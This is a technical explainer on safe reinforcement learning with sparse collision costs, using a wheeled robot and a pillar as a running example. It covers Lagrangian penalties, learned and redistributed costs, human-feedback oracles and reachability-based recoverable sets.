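If the measured cost is over budget, the penalty rises. If it is under budget, the penalty falls, but never below zero.

Before the first collision, the measured cost is zero, so the multiplier stays at zero or falls towards it. The wheeled robot loses a point for every step, and its shortest routes run along the pillar's surface. Training therefore pushes it closer to the pillar while the penalty is weakest.

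Rare collisions also make the measured cost unreliable. With a budget of 0.01 collisions per episode and batches of 100 episodes, a policy that collides at twice the permitted rate has no collisions in 13% of batches, which lowers the penalty. It has exactly one in another 27%, which matches the budget and leaves the penalty unchanged. A policy that collides at half the permitted rate has two or more collisions in 9% of batches, which raises the penalty even though the policy is within budget.

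The multiplier would tend to oscillate even with perfect measurements, and sparse costs add noise and delay to that cycle. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the budget. The penalty is then too strong and the policy becomes overcautious, so the multiplier falls until the policy starts violating the constraint again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recorded this cycle with a simulated four-legged robot, where the penalty lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. The budget in that experiment was 200 per episode, so the cycle appeared even though costs were not rare.

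Stooke and colleagues damped the oscillation by making the penalty respond to the current violation and its trend as well as to the accumulated total. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, found that this remedy needs careful tuning. Their own controller, which estimates disturbances and corrects for them, reduced violations by up to 74% in simulation. The method in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts an additional penalty factor to compensate for the multiplier's slow response. All three methods respond faster once the cost goes over budget, but none can detect a pillar that the robot hasn't touched.

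Raising the multiplier on cost may not make a policy safer if the policy learns from a model that predicts no cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows this with a choice between two actions and a cost budget of zero. Reward and cost are both 0 for the safe action and both 1 for the unsafe one. The cost model's data contained no unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the policy chooses the unsafe one. Each real violation raises the multiplier, but multiplying a predicted cost of 0 still gives no penalty, so the unsafe action keeps its advantage of 1. The policy can't improve until the cost model learns from the violations.

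### The same algorithm with a denser cost

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested how much a denser signal helps when the learning algorithm, PPO, stays the same. PPO is a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy. A simulated robot arm had to move its tip past two round pillars to a goal. The policy received no information about the pillars, but their layout was the same in every episode apart from small random movements.

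One version of the reward penalized only steps inside a pillar. Another added a penalty that began 8 cm from the surface and grew as the tip came closer. Hao trained 30 policies with each version and tested them every 15,000 steps, up to 150,000. With the proximity penalty, all 30 policies stopped colliding in the tests, and 16 had stopped by the first test. With the contact penalty alone, only 21 stopped, usually much later.

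Hao then made the pillars thicker than the 30 mm radius used in training. A third group of ten policies had trained with a contact penalty 50 times larger and no proximity penalty:

| Result | Contact penalty | 50 times larger contact penalty | Contact and proximity penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average closest distance in training layout | 9.6 mm | 17.3 mm | 47.9 mm |
| Reached goal safely, 30 mm radius | 92.5% | 90.2% | 94.3% |
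| Reached goal safely, 40 mm radius | 32.9% | 55.6% | 94.3% |
| Reached goal safely, 55 mm radius | 9.5% | 18.0% | 89.4% |

The larger penalty raised the weight on the sparse cost, as a Lagrange multiplier does. It helped a little, and unevenly from run to run, because it still gave the policy no information about distance. The proximity penalty made paths about 19% longer, and the arm missed more of the farthest goals.

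The experiment is limited evidence about safe exploration. Both penalties were part of the reward, with no separate cost or budget. The simulated arm could pass through the pillars, and the periodic policy tests did not count collisions during training. The training program also needed the pillars' positions and radius to calculate the proximity penalty.

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) ran a similar comparison with a separate cost and a budget of zero, using PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, an algorithm that limits each update to changes predicted to stay within budget. When only violations had a cost, both algorithms kept violating the constraint even after training had settled. The researchers then assigned a cost to every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard, in proportion to the distance moved. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and still got a satisfactory reward.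 CPO reached zero violations quickly but lost much of its reward.

Small changes to the cost formula affected the results. When He and colleagues also gave the robot a negative cost for moving away from a hazard, neither algorithm reached zero violations, presumably because the negative cost of retreating could offset the cost of approaching. A dense cost can therefore be worse than it looks, and the best formula may depend on the algorithm.

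### Sparse labels around an irregular obstacle

A sparse cost is harder to use when the robot has to go around an obstacle. If the wheeled robot drives straight ahead and touches the pillar at (−0.5, 0), it can learn from the contact to stop, but not whether to go left or right. A distance-based cost would provide an earlier signal, but it wouldn't show which way to turn either, because the quickest way to gain distance from that point is to reverse.

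*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives related evidence about rewards. It trained PPO to cross a grid containing lava, with extra reward for progress towards the goal. Measuring progress by the shortest route around the lava sped up learning, whereas measuring it in a straight line gave no clear benefit. Even with the route-based reward, some runs with a smaller field of view got stuck in loops and never learned the task. A denser signal seems to help most when it reflects the shape of the obstacles.

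The robot also learns little about that shape from a few contacts. Three touches on the near side of the pillar could come from a thin post, a round pillar or the end of a long wall. If the robot knew that the obstacle was a circle, three accurate contact points would be enough to calculate its whole outline. For an L-shaped or hollow obstacle, the robot would need contacts on every side, and each contact is another violation.

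The critic has to estimate the cost at points between the contacts. Suppose a thin wall runs along $x = 0$, with a doorway from $y = -0.3$ to $y = 0.3$. The robot touched the wall on both sides of the doorway, at (0, 0.4) and (0, −0.4). It also recorded safe readings half a metre in front of the wall, at $y = -0.4$, 0 and 0.4. Farther along, it drove past both faces of the wall at a distance of 20 cm and recorded safe readings at (−0.2, 2) and (0.2, 2).

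A simple smooth critic could predict immediate contact by averaging the labels, with more weight on nearby ones. Suppose the weighting is bell-shaped, and a label 30 cm away counts about 60% as much as one at the same spot. This critic predicts 0.64 in the middle of the doorway, which is open, and practically 0 at (0, 2), which is inside the wall. Neural networks fill gaps less predictably, but they lack the same information. Less smoothing doesn't help here. If a label counts 60% as much at 20 cm instead of 30 cm, the prediction in the doorway rises to 0.83, because the two contacts are the nearest labels, and the prediction at (0, 2) stays practically 0.

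If the critic marks the wall as open, the robot may drive into it, and the collision provides the missing label. But if the critic marks the doorway as blocked, a cautious robot stays away and never collects the safe readings that would correct the mistake.

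## Can rare safety labels be turned into a useful cost?

A cost that rises as the robot approaches a collision would be more useful than the bumper reading. Building one requires information that the bumper doesn't provide. This can come from a distance sensor, a running count of past costs, a comparison of many safe and unsafe episodes, or a person who judges an action before the robot tries it.

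### Measuring the distance

Suppose the wheeled robot has a range sensor during training. An engineer can then charge it for every step that reduces its margin, as He and colleagues did with their hand-made cost:

$$c_t = \max\big(h(s_{t-1}) - h(s_t),\ 0\big)$$

With this cost, CPO was safe but lost much of its reward, and the pillar example shows how that can happen. The robot starts with a margin of 1.5 m, so passing the pillar at a margin of 0.3 m incurs a cost of at least 1.2, however carefully it drives. With a budget of zero, the robot can never move closer to the pillar, so it has to follow a half-circle 6.3 m long, although the shortest safe route is about 4.1 m.

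Tightening the budget is no substitute for a better cost. He and colleagues also tested the original cost, which is zero except at a violation, with a budget below zero. No policy can meet such a budget, because the cost is never negative. At a budget of −1, CPO reached zero violations but again lost much of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a budget of zero.

They then automated the search for a cost. Each candidate was a small neural network (41 parameters) that converted range-sensor readings into an extra cost, added to the usual cost of a violation. The search started with 50 random candidates. For each one, the team trained a CPO policy and a PPO-Lagrangian policy and measured how often the trained policies violated the constraint. They kept the best 10% of candidates, ranking them by reward once enough had reached zero violations. They created the next generation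 by copying these and either adding random noise to the parameters or rescaling them.

The winning cost was high in a band around each hazard, which in effect widened the hazard. With this cost, both algorithms converged to zero violations in the original task and in three variants with a different goal or type of obstacle. The cost also worked for a simulated car. For a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, and CPO learned nothing useful with or without the extra cost. A hand-tuned safety margin also eliminated violations, but policies trained with it earned much less reward.

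This search isn't practical on a physical robot because each generation takes 100 complete training runs, and the robots violate the constraint during those runs. An engineer would have to run the search in simulation and transfer the finished cost to the robot, but He and colleagues warn that this cost is tied to the features of Safety Gym.

AutoCost dates from 2023. The proximity penalty that Hao tested in November 2026 went back to a formula written by hand. It comes from artificial potential fields, which robot planners have long used to push paths away from obstacles. When the arm's tip is outside a pillar but within 8 cm of it, the penalty at each step is

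$$1.5\left(\frac{0.08 - h(s)}{0.08}\right)^2$$

with $h(s)$ in metres. This gives 1.5 at the surface, 0.375 at 4 cm and 0 at 8 cm. The penalty depends on how close the tip is, regardless of whether it is approaching, so a route that stays 8 cm clear costs nothing.

The main experiment let the simulated arm pass through the pillars because, in preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy without the proximity penalty ended up colliding 100% of the time. One possible explanation is that the arm lost reward at every step before it reached the goal, while the penalty for contact was small, so crashing early lost less reward than continuing. A physical collision often ends the episode, so a contact penalty that works in a simulation where the arm can pass through obstacles may fail on a real robot.

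When Hao gave the policy the pillars' positions but no proximity penalty, the arm still collided in 13.5% of test episodes with pillars the same size as in training. With the penalty added, it had no collisions at that size. But doubling the penalty's weight prevented three out of ten policies from learning to reach the goal.

A distance-based cost lets the robot learn from near misses, without having to collide. But if distances are available throughout the task, the robot may not need to learn obstacle avoidance. In the same simulation, a conventional potential-field planner that used the pillars' positions and radius never collided and reached 90% of the goals, although its paths were more than twice as long.

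### Counting what is left of the budget

A robot without a distance sensor can still keep track of the cost it has incurred. Simmer, the method that Sootla and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to the robot's state:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this subtracts each cost from the budget. Suppose the robot has a budget of 3 and must cross a muddy patch where each step costs 1. Two routes meet in the middle, one after two muddy steps and the other after none. If the policy receives only the robot's position, it has to continue the same way in both cases and may exceed the budget. Adding $z_t$ as an input lets it take the muddier route onward only when enough budget is left.

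Simmer also starts training with a stricter budget than the real one and relaxes it gradually. In Safety Gym, the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Sootla and colleagues had noticed that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost during training.

They tried two ways of adjusting the schedule automatically. The first was a PI controller, a standard feedback rule. It compares the measured cost with a planned budget, then changes the actual budget according to the current gap and the sum of recent gaps. The second used Q-learning to decide after each round whether to lower, keep or raise the budget, with a reward for lowering it after an overspend and for raising it when the cost was well below the limit.

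In a simulated pendulum task, both schedules reduced the number of episodes that exceeded the budget. When the constraint applied only to the average cost, adding $z_t$ to the state was enough to nearly eliminate violations, so the schedules were unnecessary. In Safety Gym, Simmer earned about as much reward as the PID Lagrangian method it was built on and generally incurred less cost during training.

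Simmer still learns from real violations, including an initial burst of them, and Sootla and colleagues offer no proof of safety. It is also poorly suited to collisions because, with a budget of zero, $z_t$ gives no warning and stays at zero until the robot hits the pillar.

### One label for a whole episode

Suppose a person watches a recording of each drive and marks it safe or unsafe. An unsafe label shows that something went wrong but not which step caused it.

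*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF, a method that learns a cost for each step from safety labels on whole episodes or shorter segments. RLSF collects episodes with the current policy and shows some of them to an evaluator, either a person or a program. The evaluator marks an episode or segment as unsafe if any step in it was unsafe, and every step in it gets the same label. From these labels, a classifier learns to assign a cost of 1 to steps that occur more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. PPO-Lagrangian then trains the policy with these costs, and the cycle repeats.

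If the labels are correct, an unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so the rule catches every unsafe step in the data and its only mistakes are false alarms. For example, the wheeled robot begins every drive at (−2, 0). If 60% of the labelled drives end in a collision, the starting point occurs more often in unsafe drives, and the rule gives it a cost of 1. More safe drives can correct the mistake. Shorter segments also help, but they require more labels.

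Because the learned cost errs only by being too high, Chirra and colleagues can prove that any policy within budget under the learned cost is also within budget under the true cost. The proof assumes that the labelled data cover every state. It applies to a given policy once the cost has been learned, so it doesn't guarantee safety during training.

RLSF saves labels by collecting them only for episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states. Across its simulated tasks, the average number of labelled episodes ranged from about 650 to 7,900. One label per episode was enough for tasks with a speed limit or a fixed boundary. Tasks with small obstacles needed a label for every step because contact was brief. One such task used 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps, or nearly 8 million labels. A script supplied them, but a person giving one label per second would need about three months without a break.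 A bumper can label contact automatically, so RLSF seems most useful for harm that a person can recognise but no sensor measures.

The learned cost can also transfer between robots. Chirra and colleagues learned one with Safety Gym's simple Point robot, then used it to train a four-legged robot. With a budget of 40, the four-legged robot's average cost was 37.3, compared with 40.9 when it trained with the true cost. It also earned slightly less reward with the learned cost. Training could perhaps use a cheap robot instead of an expensive one for some of the collisions, as long as both sense obstacles in the same way.

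Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, estimate how much each step changed the chance that the episode was safe. Their method, TraCeS, gives step $t$ a score $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole episode was safe:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_0 \times p_1 \times \dots \times p_{T-1}$$

Suppose the estimated probability is 0.98 after the first step, 0.95 after the second and 0.38 after the third. The scores $p_t$ are then 0.98, 0.97 and 0.40. The corresponding costs, $-\log p_t$, are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.92, so the third step accounts for most of the total cost.

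The policy has to keep the expected total of these costs below $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. If the model is accurate, at least 90% of episodes are safe. The policy also receives the model's running summary of the episode, which plays a similar role to Simmer's remaining budget. Unlike Simmer and RLSF, TraCeS doesn't need the true budget.

Low and Kumar first trained the safety model on existing labelled data until it was about 95% accurate. During reinforcement learning, they labelled selected new episodes and retrained the model. They tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden budget of 25, and the trained policies had an average cost below 25 in all of them. They also gave RLSF the same initial data and told it the budget. The results for eight of the tasks were:

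| Task | Labelled episodes, RLSF | Labelled episodes, TraCeS | Average cost, RLSF | Average cost, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 3,244 | 5,830 | 1.6 | 16.2 |
| Point Circle 2 | 3,422 | 5,465 | 2.6 | 19.8 |
| Car Circle 1 | 7,479 | 4,005 | 33.8 | 11.3 |
| Car Circle 2 | 7,601 | 4,341 | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| Ant | 9,036 | 4,657 | 5.8 | 19.5 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,349 | 2,749 | 0.5 | 22.4 |
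| Hopper | 6,690 | 2,993 | 20.4 | 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 15,227 | 5,735 | 0.3 | 24.1 |

TraCeS needed fewer labels in six of the eight tasks, while RLSF had the lower average cost in five. RLSF's cautious behavior didn't always reduce its reward. In Walker2d, it got a higher reward than TraCeS but used almost three times as many labels.

The costs that TraCeS inferred usually peaked just after the true total cost passed 25, because the label changed from safe to unsafe at that point. A robot that has to brake early needs the warning sooner, so a cost critic still has to propagate the signal back to earlier steps.

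RLSF and TraCeS both collect labels while the robot trains. The August 2026 method in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* uses only a fixed log of past episodes. A neural network with a memory reads each episode step by step and predicts its final label $C$, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. If $\hat C_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the cost of that step is the change in the prediction:

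$$\tilde c_t = \hat C_t - \hat C_{t-1}, \qquad \hat C_{-1} = 0$$

The last step also receives the remaining error, $C - \hat C_T$. Suppose two drives begin with the same approach to the pillar, but only one ends in a collision:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision: prediction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.85 | |
| Collision: cost | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 |
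| Near miss: prediction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Near miss: cost | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0 |

The approach is assigned a cost of 0.40 in both drives, and turning away reduces the total cost. Unlike the negative costs that He and colleagues tried, this reduction can't hide a violation, because every unsafe episode still has a total cost of 1.

Since the totals don't change, the same policies stay within the budget. The paper proves this for any predictor, though an inaccurate one can still assign cost to the wrong steps. The equality holds for undiscounted totals. With a discount factor below 1, moving a cost to an earlier step gives it more weight.

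The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In HighwayEnv, a car drives through motorway traffic, and coming within 0.2 distance units of another vehicle is unsafe. In Safe-FetchReach, a robot arm with seven joints reaches for targets while avoiding a forbidden sphere. The researchers recorded 5,000 episodes in each simulation, using policies trained to do the task without regard for safety. A program cut each recording at the first unsafe step. The researchers then trained new policies with BCQ-Lagrangian, which combines a Lagrange multiplier with a rule that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

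Redistributing the cost reduced violation rates roughly fivefold, with no statistically significant loss of reward. In HighwayEnv, a critic trained on the original labels predicted almost no cost until the car was already in an unsafe position. With redistributed costs, the prediction rose gradually as the car approached traffic. The method was also less sensitive than the alternatives to labeling mistakes, which were simulated by moving the marked moment by up to 15 steps and, separately, by reversing 20% of the labels.

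These results depend on violations already recorded in the log. The team also trained policies with several budgets and evaluated the one with the fewest violations. On a physical robot, this choice could require test drives with further violations. The predictor also learns which situations tend to precede a violation, but those situations may not cause it. If the logged car often changed lanes before a crash, the predictor could give lane changes a high cost even if the real cause was speed.

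### Asking before acting

A person can often tell that driving into a pillar would be unsafe without watching it happen. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, use such judgements in an algorithm called SABRE. Between episodes, the robot can show an oracle, such as its owner, any state it has visited and ask which actions would be safe there. The oracle can therefore label actions the robot has never tried.

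SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules and discards any that contradict the oracle's answers. A policy is allowed only if every remaining rule considers all its actions safe, or if it is the one policy known to be safe from the beginning, such as standing still. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Train an allowed policy to reach states where the remaining rules disagree about some action.
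2. Run that policy for several episodes, and ask the oracle about the disputed actions in the states it visited.
3. Repeat these two steps several times, then update the set of allowed policies and start another round.
4. After the last round, train for the actual task, again using only allowed policies.

Suppose the wheeled robot moves in steps of 30 cm and initially knows only that standing still is safe. Under each candidate rule, driving forward is safe up to some point and unsafe beyond it. The robot first asks its owner whether one step forward is safe. The owner says it is, so in the next round the robot can move there and ask again. At the pillar's surface, the owner says that another step would be unsafe, so the robot finds the pillar without pressing the bumper.

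Bennett and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the robot never takes an unsafe action during training, whereas the usual guarantee holds only with high probability. The final policy is, with high probability, close to the best safe one. The number of questions grows polynomially with the required accuracy and more slowly than the number of episodes.

The proof assumes that the oracle is always right, that the safe policy works everywhere and that the underlying learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. It also assumes that the true safety rule is among the candidates, which is a serious problem for nonconvex constraints. Suppose each candidate rule divides the floor with a straight line and labels one side safe. If the owner confirms that (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8) are safe, the points between them, including the pillar's centre, are also safe under every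 remaining rule. The algorithm could then allow the robot to drive into the pillar. A richer set of rules avoids this error but requires more questions because there are more candidates to rule out.

*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) objects to the assumption that a safe action always exists. Even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action when travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. The paper's method, LoBiSaRL, requires all remaining steps of the episode to be safe with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

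LoBiSaRL models the probability that an action is safe as

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, a) = \mu\big(w \cdot \phi(s,a)\big)$$

The designer supplies the list of features $\phi$, the robot learns the list of weights $w$, and the increasing function $\mu$ converts the weighted sum to a probability. The features determine which boundaries between safe and unsafe the model can represent. With only $x$, $y$ and a constant, the boundary is a straight line. Adding $x^2 + y^2$ allows a circle of any size and position, which is enough for the pillar but not for an L-shaped obstacle.

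To look ahead, the method also needs a known conservative policy, such as driving slowly. If $a^\sharp$ is that policy's action, LoBiSaRL assumes that the state changes in one step by at most

$$\bar d + \eta\,\lVert a - a^\sharp \rVert$$

where $\bar d$ and $\eta$ are constants. It also assumes that similar states and actions have similar features. Together, these assumptions limit how much safety can deteriorate in one step, so the robot can plan for the worst case. It needs a larger margin when more steps remain or when its policy departs further from the conservative one.

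LoBiSaRL receives labels only for actions the robot takes. Unlike SABRE, it can't obtain a label for a dangerous action in advance, so it has to infer the danger from the features. Wachi and colleagues prove that LoBiSaRL satisfies the long-term constraint with high probability, and report that in experiments it was safer than existing methods without a significant loss of reward.

Chirra and colleagues point out that SABRE had not been adapted to complex environments. Two later methods, theirs and TraCeS, handle harder tasks but don't guarantee safety during training. A safety filter can also replace the human oracle. For instance, S-3PO, the method in *Learn With Imagination*, adds an imaginary cost for unsafe actions that its filter has blocked.

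### Errors where no failure has occurred

A learned cost can be wrong in situations where the robot has never failed. If the estimate is too high, the robot may avoid those situations and never correct it. For example, a robot that wrongly judges a doorway to be blocked may never try to go through it.

Chirra and colleagues saw signs of this in simulation. When RLSF kept only the feedback from roughly the last two rounds, its policies became too cautious. They suggest that the classifier forgot earlier labels and overestimated the cost in some regions, which the policy then avoided. Keeping old labels helps prevent forgetting, but it can't provide labels for places the robot has never visited.

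SABRE and LoBiSaRL treat anything uncertain as unsafe, which prevents collisions as long as their assumptions hold. RLSF tends to overestimate cost, but this gives less protection because it applies only to states in the labelled data. For other states, its classifier could still predict a cost of zero. Caution can make the doorway problem worse, however. SABRE addresses this by visiting states where it is uncertain whether an action is safe. The wheeled robot could stop in front of the doorway and request a safety label for going through.

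Labels from existing data can reduce the number of new failures, but the failures in that data still had to happen on someone else's robot, in a simulator or under an earlier policy. Accuracy on such data can be misleading when unsafe episodes are rare, so the low costs of the finished TraCeS policies are better evidence for the method than the accuracy of its initial model. Old data may also not cover the states that a new policy visits, so Low and Kumar continue labelling during training, but those labels arrive after the robot has taken the risk.

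Asking a person before acting is the most convincing response for a physical robot, because the answer can provide a missing label without a failure. This works only if the person can recognise the danger. An owner can see a pillar in the way, but may not notice a slippery patch or a motor about to overheat. The person also has to consider the robot's speed, because a fast robot half a metre from the pillar may no longer be able to stop.

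## How can a robot tell when a collision is no longer avoidable?

A robot can be in an allowed state and already be certain to crash. Suppose the wheeled robot drives straight at the pillar at $v = 2$ m/s, can't steer, and can brake at $a = 2$ m/s². It needs one second to stop, and in that second it travels

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} = 1\ \text{m}$$

If the robot starts braking 0.99 m from the pillar, it still hits the pillar, at 0.2 m/s. With control steps of 0.1 s, the bumper closes nine steps after the collision became unavoidable, or about five steps after if the robot doesn't brake at all.

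The *recoverable set* contains the states from which some sequence of actions never violates a constraint. Papers also call it the feasible set or the viability kernel. For the robot on its straight line, a state is recoverable when the distance to the pillar is at least $v^2/4$. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the robot must be able to stay safe despite any disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a push.

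### Speed makes obstacles larger

For a robot heading straight at the pillar, a collision becomes unavoidable 0.25 m from the surface at 1 m/s, 1 m from it at 2 m/s and 2.25 m from it at 3 m/s. When the robot is moving away from the pillar, the region to avoid is no larger than the pillar. The shape of this region therefore depends on the robot's speed and direction, even though the pillar is a circle.

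Gaps can close in the same way. Suppose a robot between two parallel walls 0.8 m apart is moving straight towards one of them. At 1 m/s it can stop in time unless it is within 25 cm of that wall. At 2 m/s it can't stop in time from anywhere between the walls, so for that speed and direction they act as a single solid obstacle. A robot driving parallel to the walls at 2 m/s can still avoid a collision. The gap also reopens for a robot that slows down before it turns, so parts of the floor that look disconnected at high speed may still be connected.

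*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) maps how the unrecoverable region grows with speed for a car on a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3. As the car sped up from 10 to 15 m/s, the region stretched mainly along the road in front of the obstacle. This is consistent with simple physics, because braking to a stop on such a road takes at least 17 m from 10 m/s and 38 m from 15 m/s. When the car pointed at an angle to the road, the region became lopsided.

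### The worst margin still ahead

To find the recoverable set, the robot needs a number that describes its future as well as its present. For a single drive, a natural choice is the smallest margin along the way. The *reachability value* $V(s)$ is the largest value of that smallest margin that any policy can achieve from state $s$:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

The robot can't change its present margin $h(s)$. It can only choose an action $a$ and continue from the next state $s'$, where the best it can achieve is $V(s')$. The smallest margin of the whole drive is the lower of the two numbers, so

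$$V(s) = \min\Big(h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big)$$

A state is recoverable exactly when $V(s) \ge 0$. When the robot heads straight for the pillar, $V$ is its distance from the surface minus $v^2/4$. At 2 m/s and 0.8 m from the surface, $h$ is 0.8, well above zero, but $V$ is −0.2. In a simulation that let the robot pass into the pillar, it would stop 20 cm inside. This approach comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory.

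The reachability value captures how small the margin gets at the worst moment, whereas a sum of costs captures how much violation there is. If the robot passes the pillar at 30 cm on one drive and at 1 cm on another, the smallest margins are 0.3 and 0.01, but the bumper gives both drives a total cost of 0. If the robot presses equally hard against the pillar for one step or for twenty, the smallest margin is the same, but the total cost is 1 or 20.

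### Making the value learnable

The equation for $V$ has too many solutions. Take a robot parked 1 m from the pillar that can only stay where it is. The next state is the same as the present one, so the equation becomes $V = \min(1, V)$. The correct answer is 1, but 0.5 and −5 satisfy it too, and an algorithm that started with one of these would never correct it. The usual remedy is to mix in some of the present margin:

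$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\Big(h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big)$$

For the parked robot, only $V = 1$ satisfies this version. Jiang and colleagues prove that each full update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, that solution approaches the original value.

A smaller $\gamma$ makes the value too optimistic. For the robot 0.8 m from the pillar at 2 m/s, the true value is −0.20. The discounted equation gives −0.16 with $\gamma = 0.99$ but +0.11 with $\gamma = 0.9$, which would mark an unavoidable collision as avoidable. Algorithms therefore often raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) discusses other discounted forms that converge and still preserve the meaning of the original value, and the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi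 Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one that can converge faster.

As with a cost critic, each update to this value normally carries a warning back only one step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, instead took the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, about 100 on average, and used the current estimate for what came after. They trained the value in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid, then applied it to recordings of people pushing the physical robot or throwing balls at it. The table compares their method with the one-step version. "Warning time" is the time left before a violation when the first warning came, as an average share of the total time before the violation. "Missed danger" is the share of states marked as safe among those that led to a violation.

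| Test | Warning time, one-step | Warning time, multi-step | Missed danger, one-step | Missed danger, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, simulated | 22% | 100% | 49% | 0.2% |
| Thrown balls, simulated | 23% | 99% | 60% | 6% |
| Balance, physical robot | 62% | 81% | 45% | 20% |
| Thrown balls, physical robot | 14% | 74% | 72% | 31% |

Looking further ahead helped in every test, but the value still missed nearly a third of the dangerous states when people threw balls at the real robot. The value also applied only to the controller running at the time, and a better controller might have recovered from states that this one couldn't.

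### A distance or a yes-or-no label

The reachability value needs a margin, but the wheeled robot's bumper only detects contact. Yang and colleagues use a value that works with a yes-or-no label. The value is $\gamma^N$ if the best available policy can delay a violation for at most $N$ steps, and 0 if it can avoid one forever, so a higher value means more danger. If the robot is 0.8 m from the pillar and moving at 2 m/s, it hits the pillar by the sixth step even with full braking, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the value is $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$.

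A robot trained on distances learns how much room it will have left. If it is trained on labels instead, it learns how soon it will crash, and all recoverable states have the same value, whether the robot will stop 1 cm or 1 m from the pillar. Discounting also weakens the signal from violations far in the future, as it does for a cost critic, so a violation 100 steps away has a value of only 0.00003.

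*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of signal on a simulated G1. The researchers trained networks to predict whether a balancing controller could return the robot to a steady upright pose within three seconds. One network learned from a continuous measure of how far the robot was from that pose, and the other learned only whether it got there. On familiar states, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.957 with the continuous signal and 0.920 with the yes-or-no signal. After unfamiliar pushes, the scores were 0.918 and 0.799.

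The yes-or-no network's main weakness was that it often classified recoverable states as unrecoverable. After unfamiliar pushes, it correctly identified 71% of the recoverable states, compared with 89% for the other network. The cutoff may explain part of that gap, since the yes-or-no network counted a state as recoverable only if the predicted chance of failure was 10% or less.

Feng and colleagues then used the continuous network to decide when a walking robot should hand over to the balancing controller. Under the longest pushes, this reduced falls from 12.2% to 8.9% of simulated trials. The network confidently predicted failure an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. They also showed the monitor running on a physical G1 but did not measure its accuracy there.

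It is possible to keep the yes-or-no label and avoid the shrinking numbers. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn a series of sets from a fixed log of past behaviour. The first set contains every allowed state. The second contains the states from which the robot can stay safe for one step, the third those from which it can stay safe for two, and so on:

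$$K_0 = \{s : h(s) \ge 0\}, \qquad K_{k+1} = \{s \in K_k : \text{some action leads to } K_k\}$$

For the robot driving toward the pillar at 2 m/s, the smallest distance in successive sets is 0, 0.19, 0.36 and 0.51 m, and it settles at 1 m after ten rounds. In each round a classifier learns from new labels of 0 and 1, so a distant danger produces as strong a signal as a near one.

The sets can only shrink, so a state that the classifier wrongly excludes can't be added back, and the next round may also exclude the states that lead to it. Wang and Zhang therefore keep any state from which the log contains a long enough safe run. They prove that the sets shrink to the true recoverable set when the robot's behaviour is known exactly. For sets learned from a log, they prove that the final set contains only recoverable states if each action has only one possible outcome and the classifier's errors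 stay below a limit. Across 17 simulated tasks, their method had the lowest average cost of those they compared.

### When the robot may already be too late

On a floor with slippery patches, the same state and the same braking may end in a collision on one drive and not on the next. A state is then recoverable only to some degree. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called RESPO that learns the probability $p(s)$ of a future violation. At each recorded step, it moves its estimate towards

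$$\max\big(c(s),\ \gamma\,p(s')\big)$$

where $c(s)$ is 1 during a violation and 0 otherwise. A yes-or-no signal is enough for this. The policy then maximises

$$\big(1-p(s)\big)\big(R(s) - \lambda C(s)\big) - p(s)\,C(s)$$

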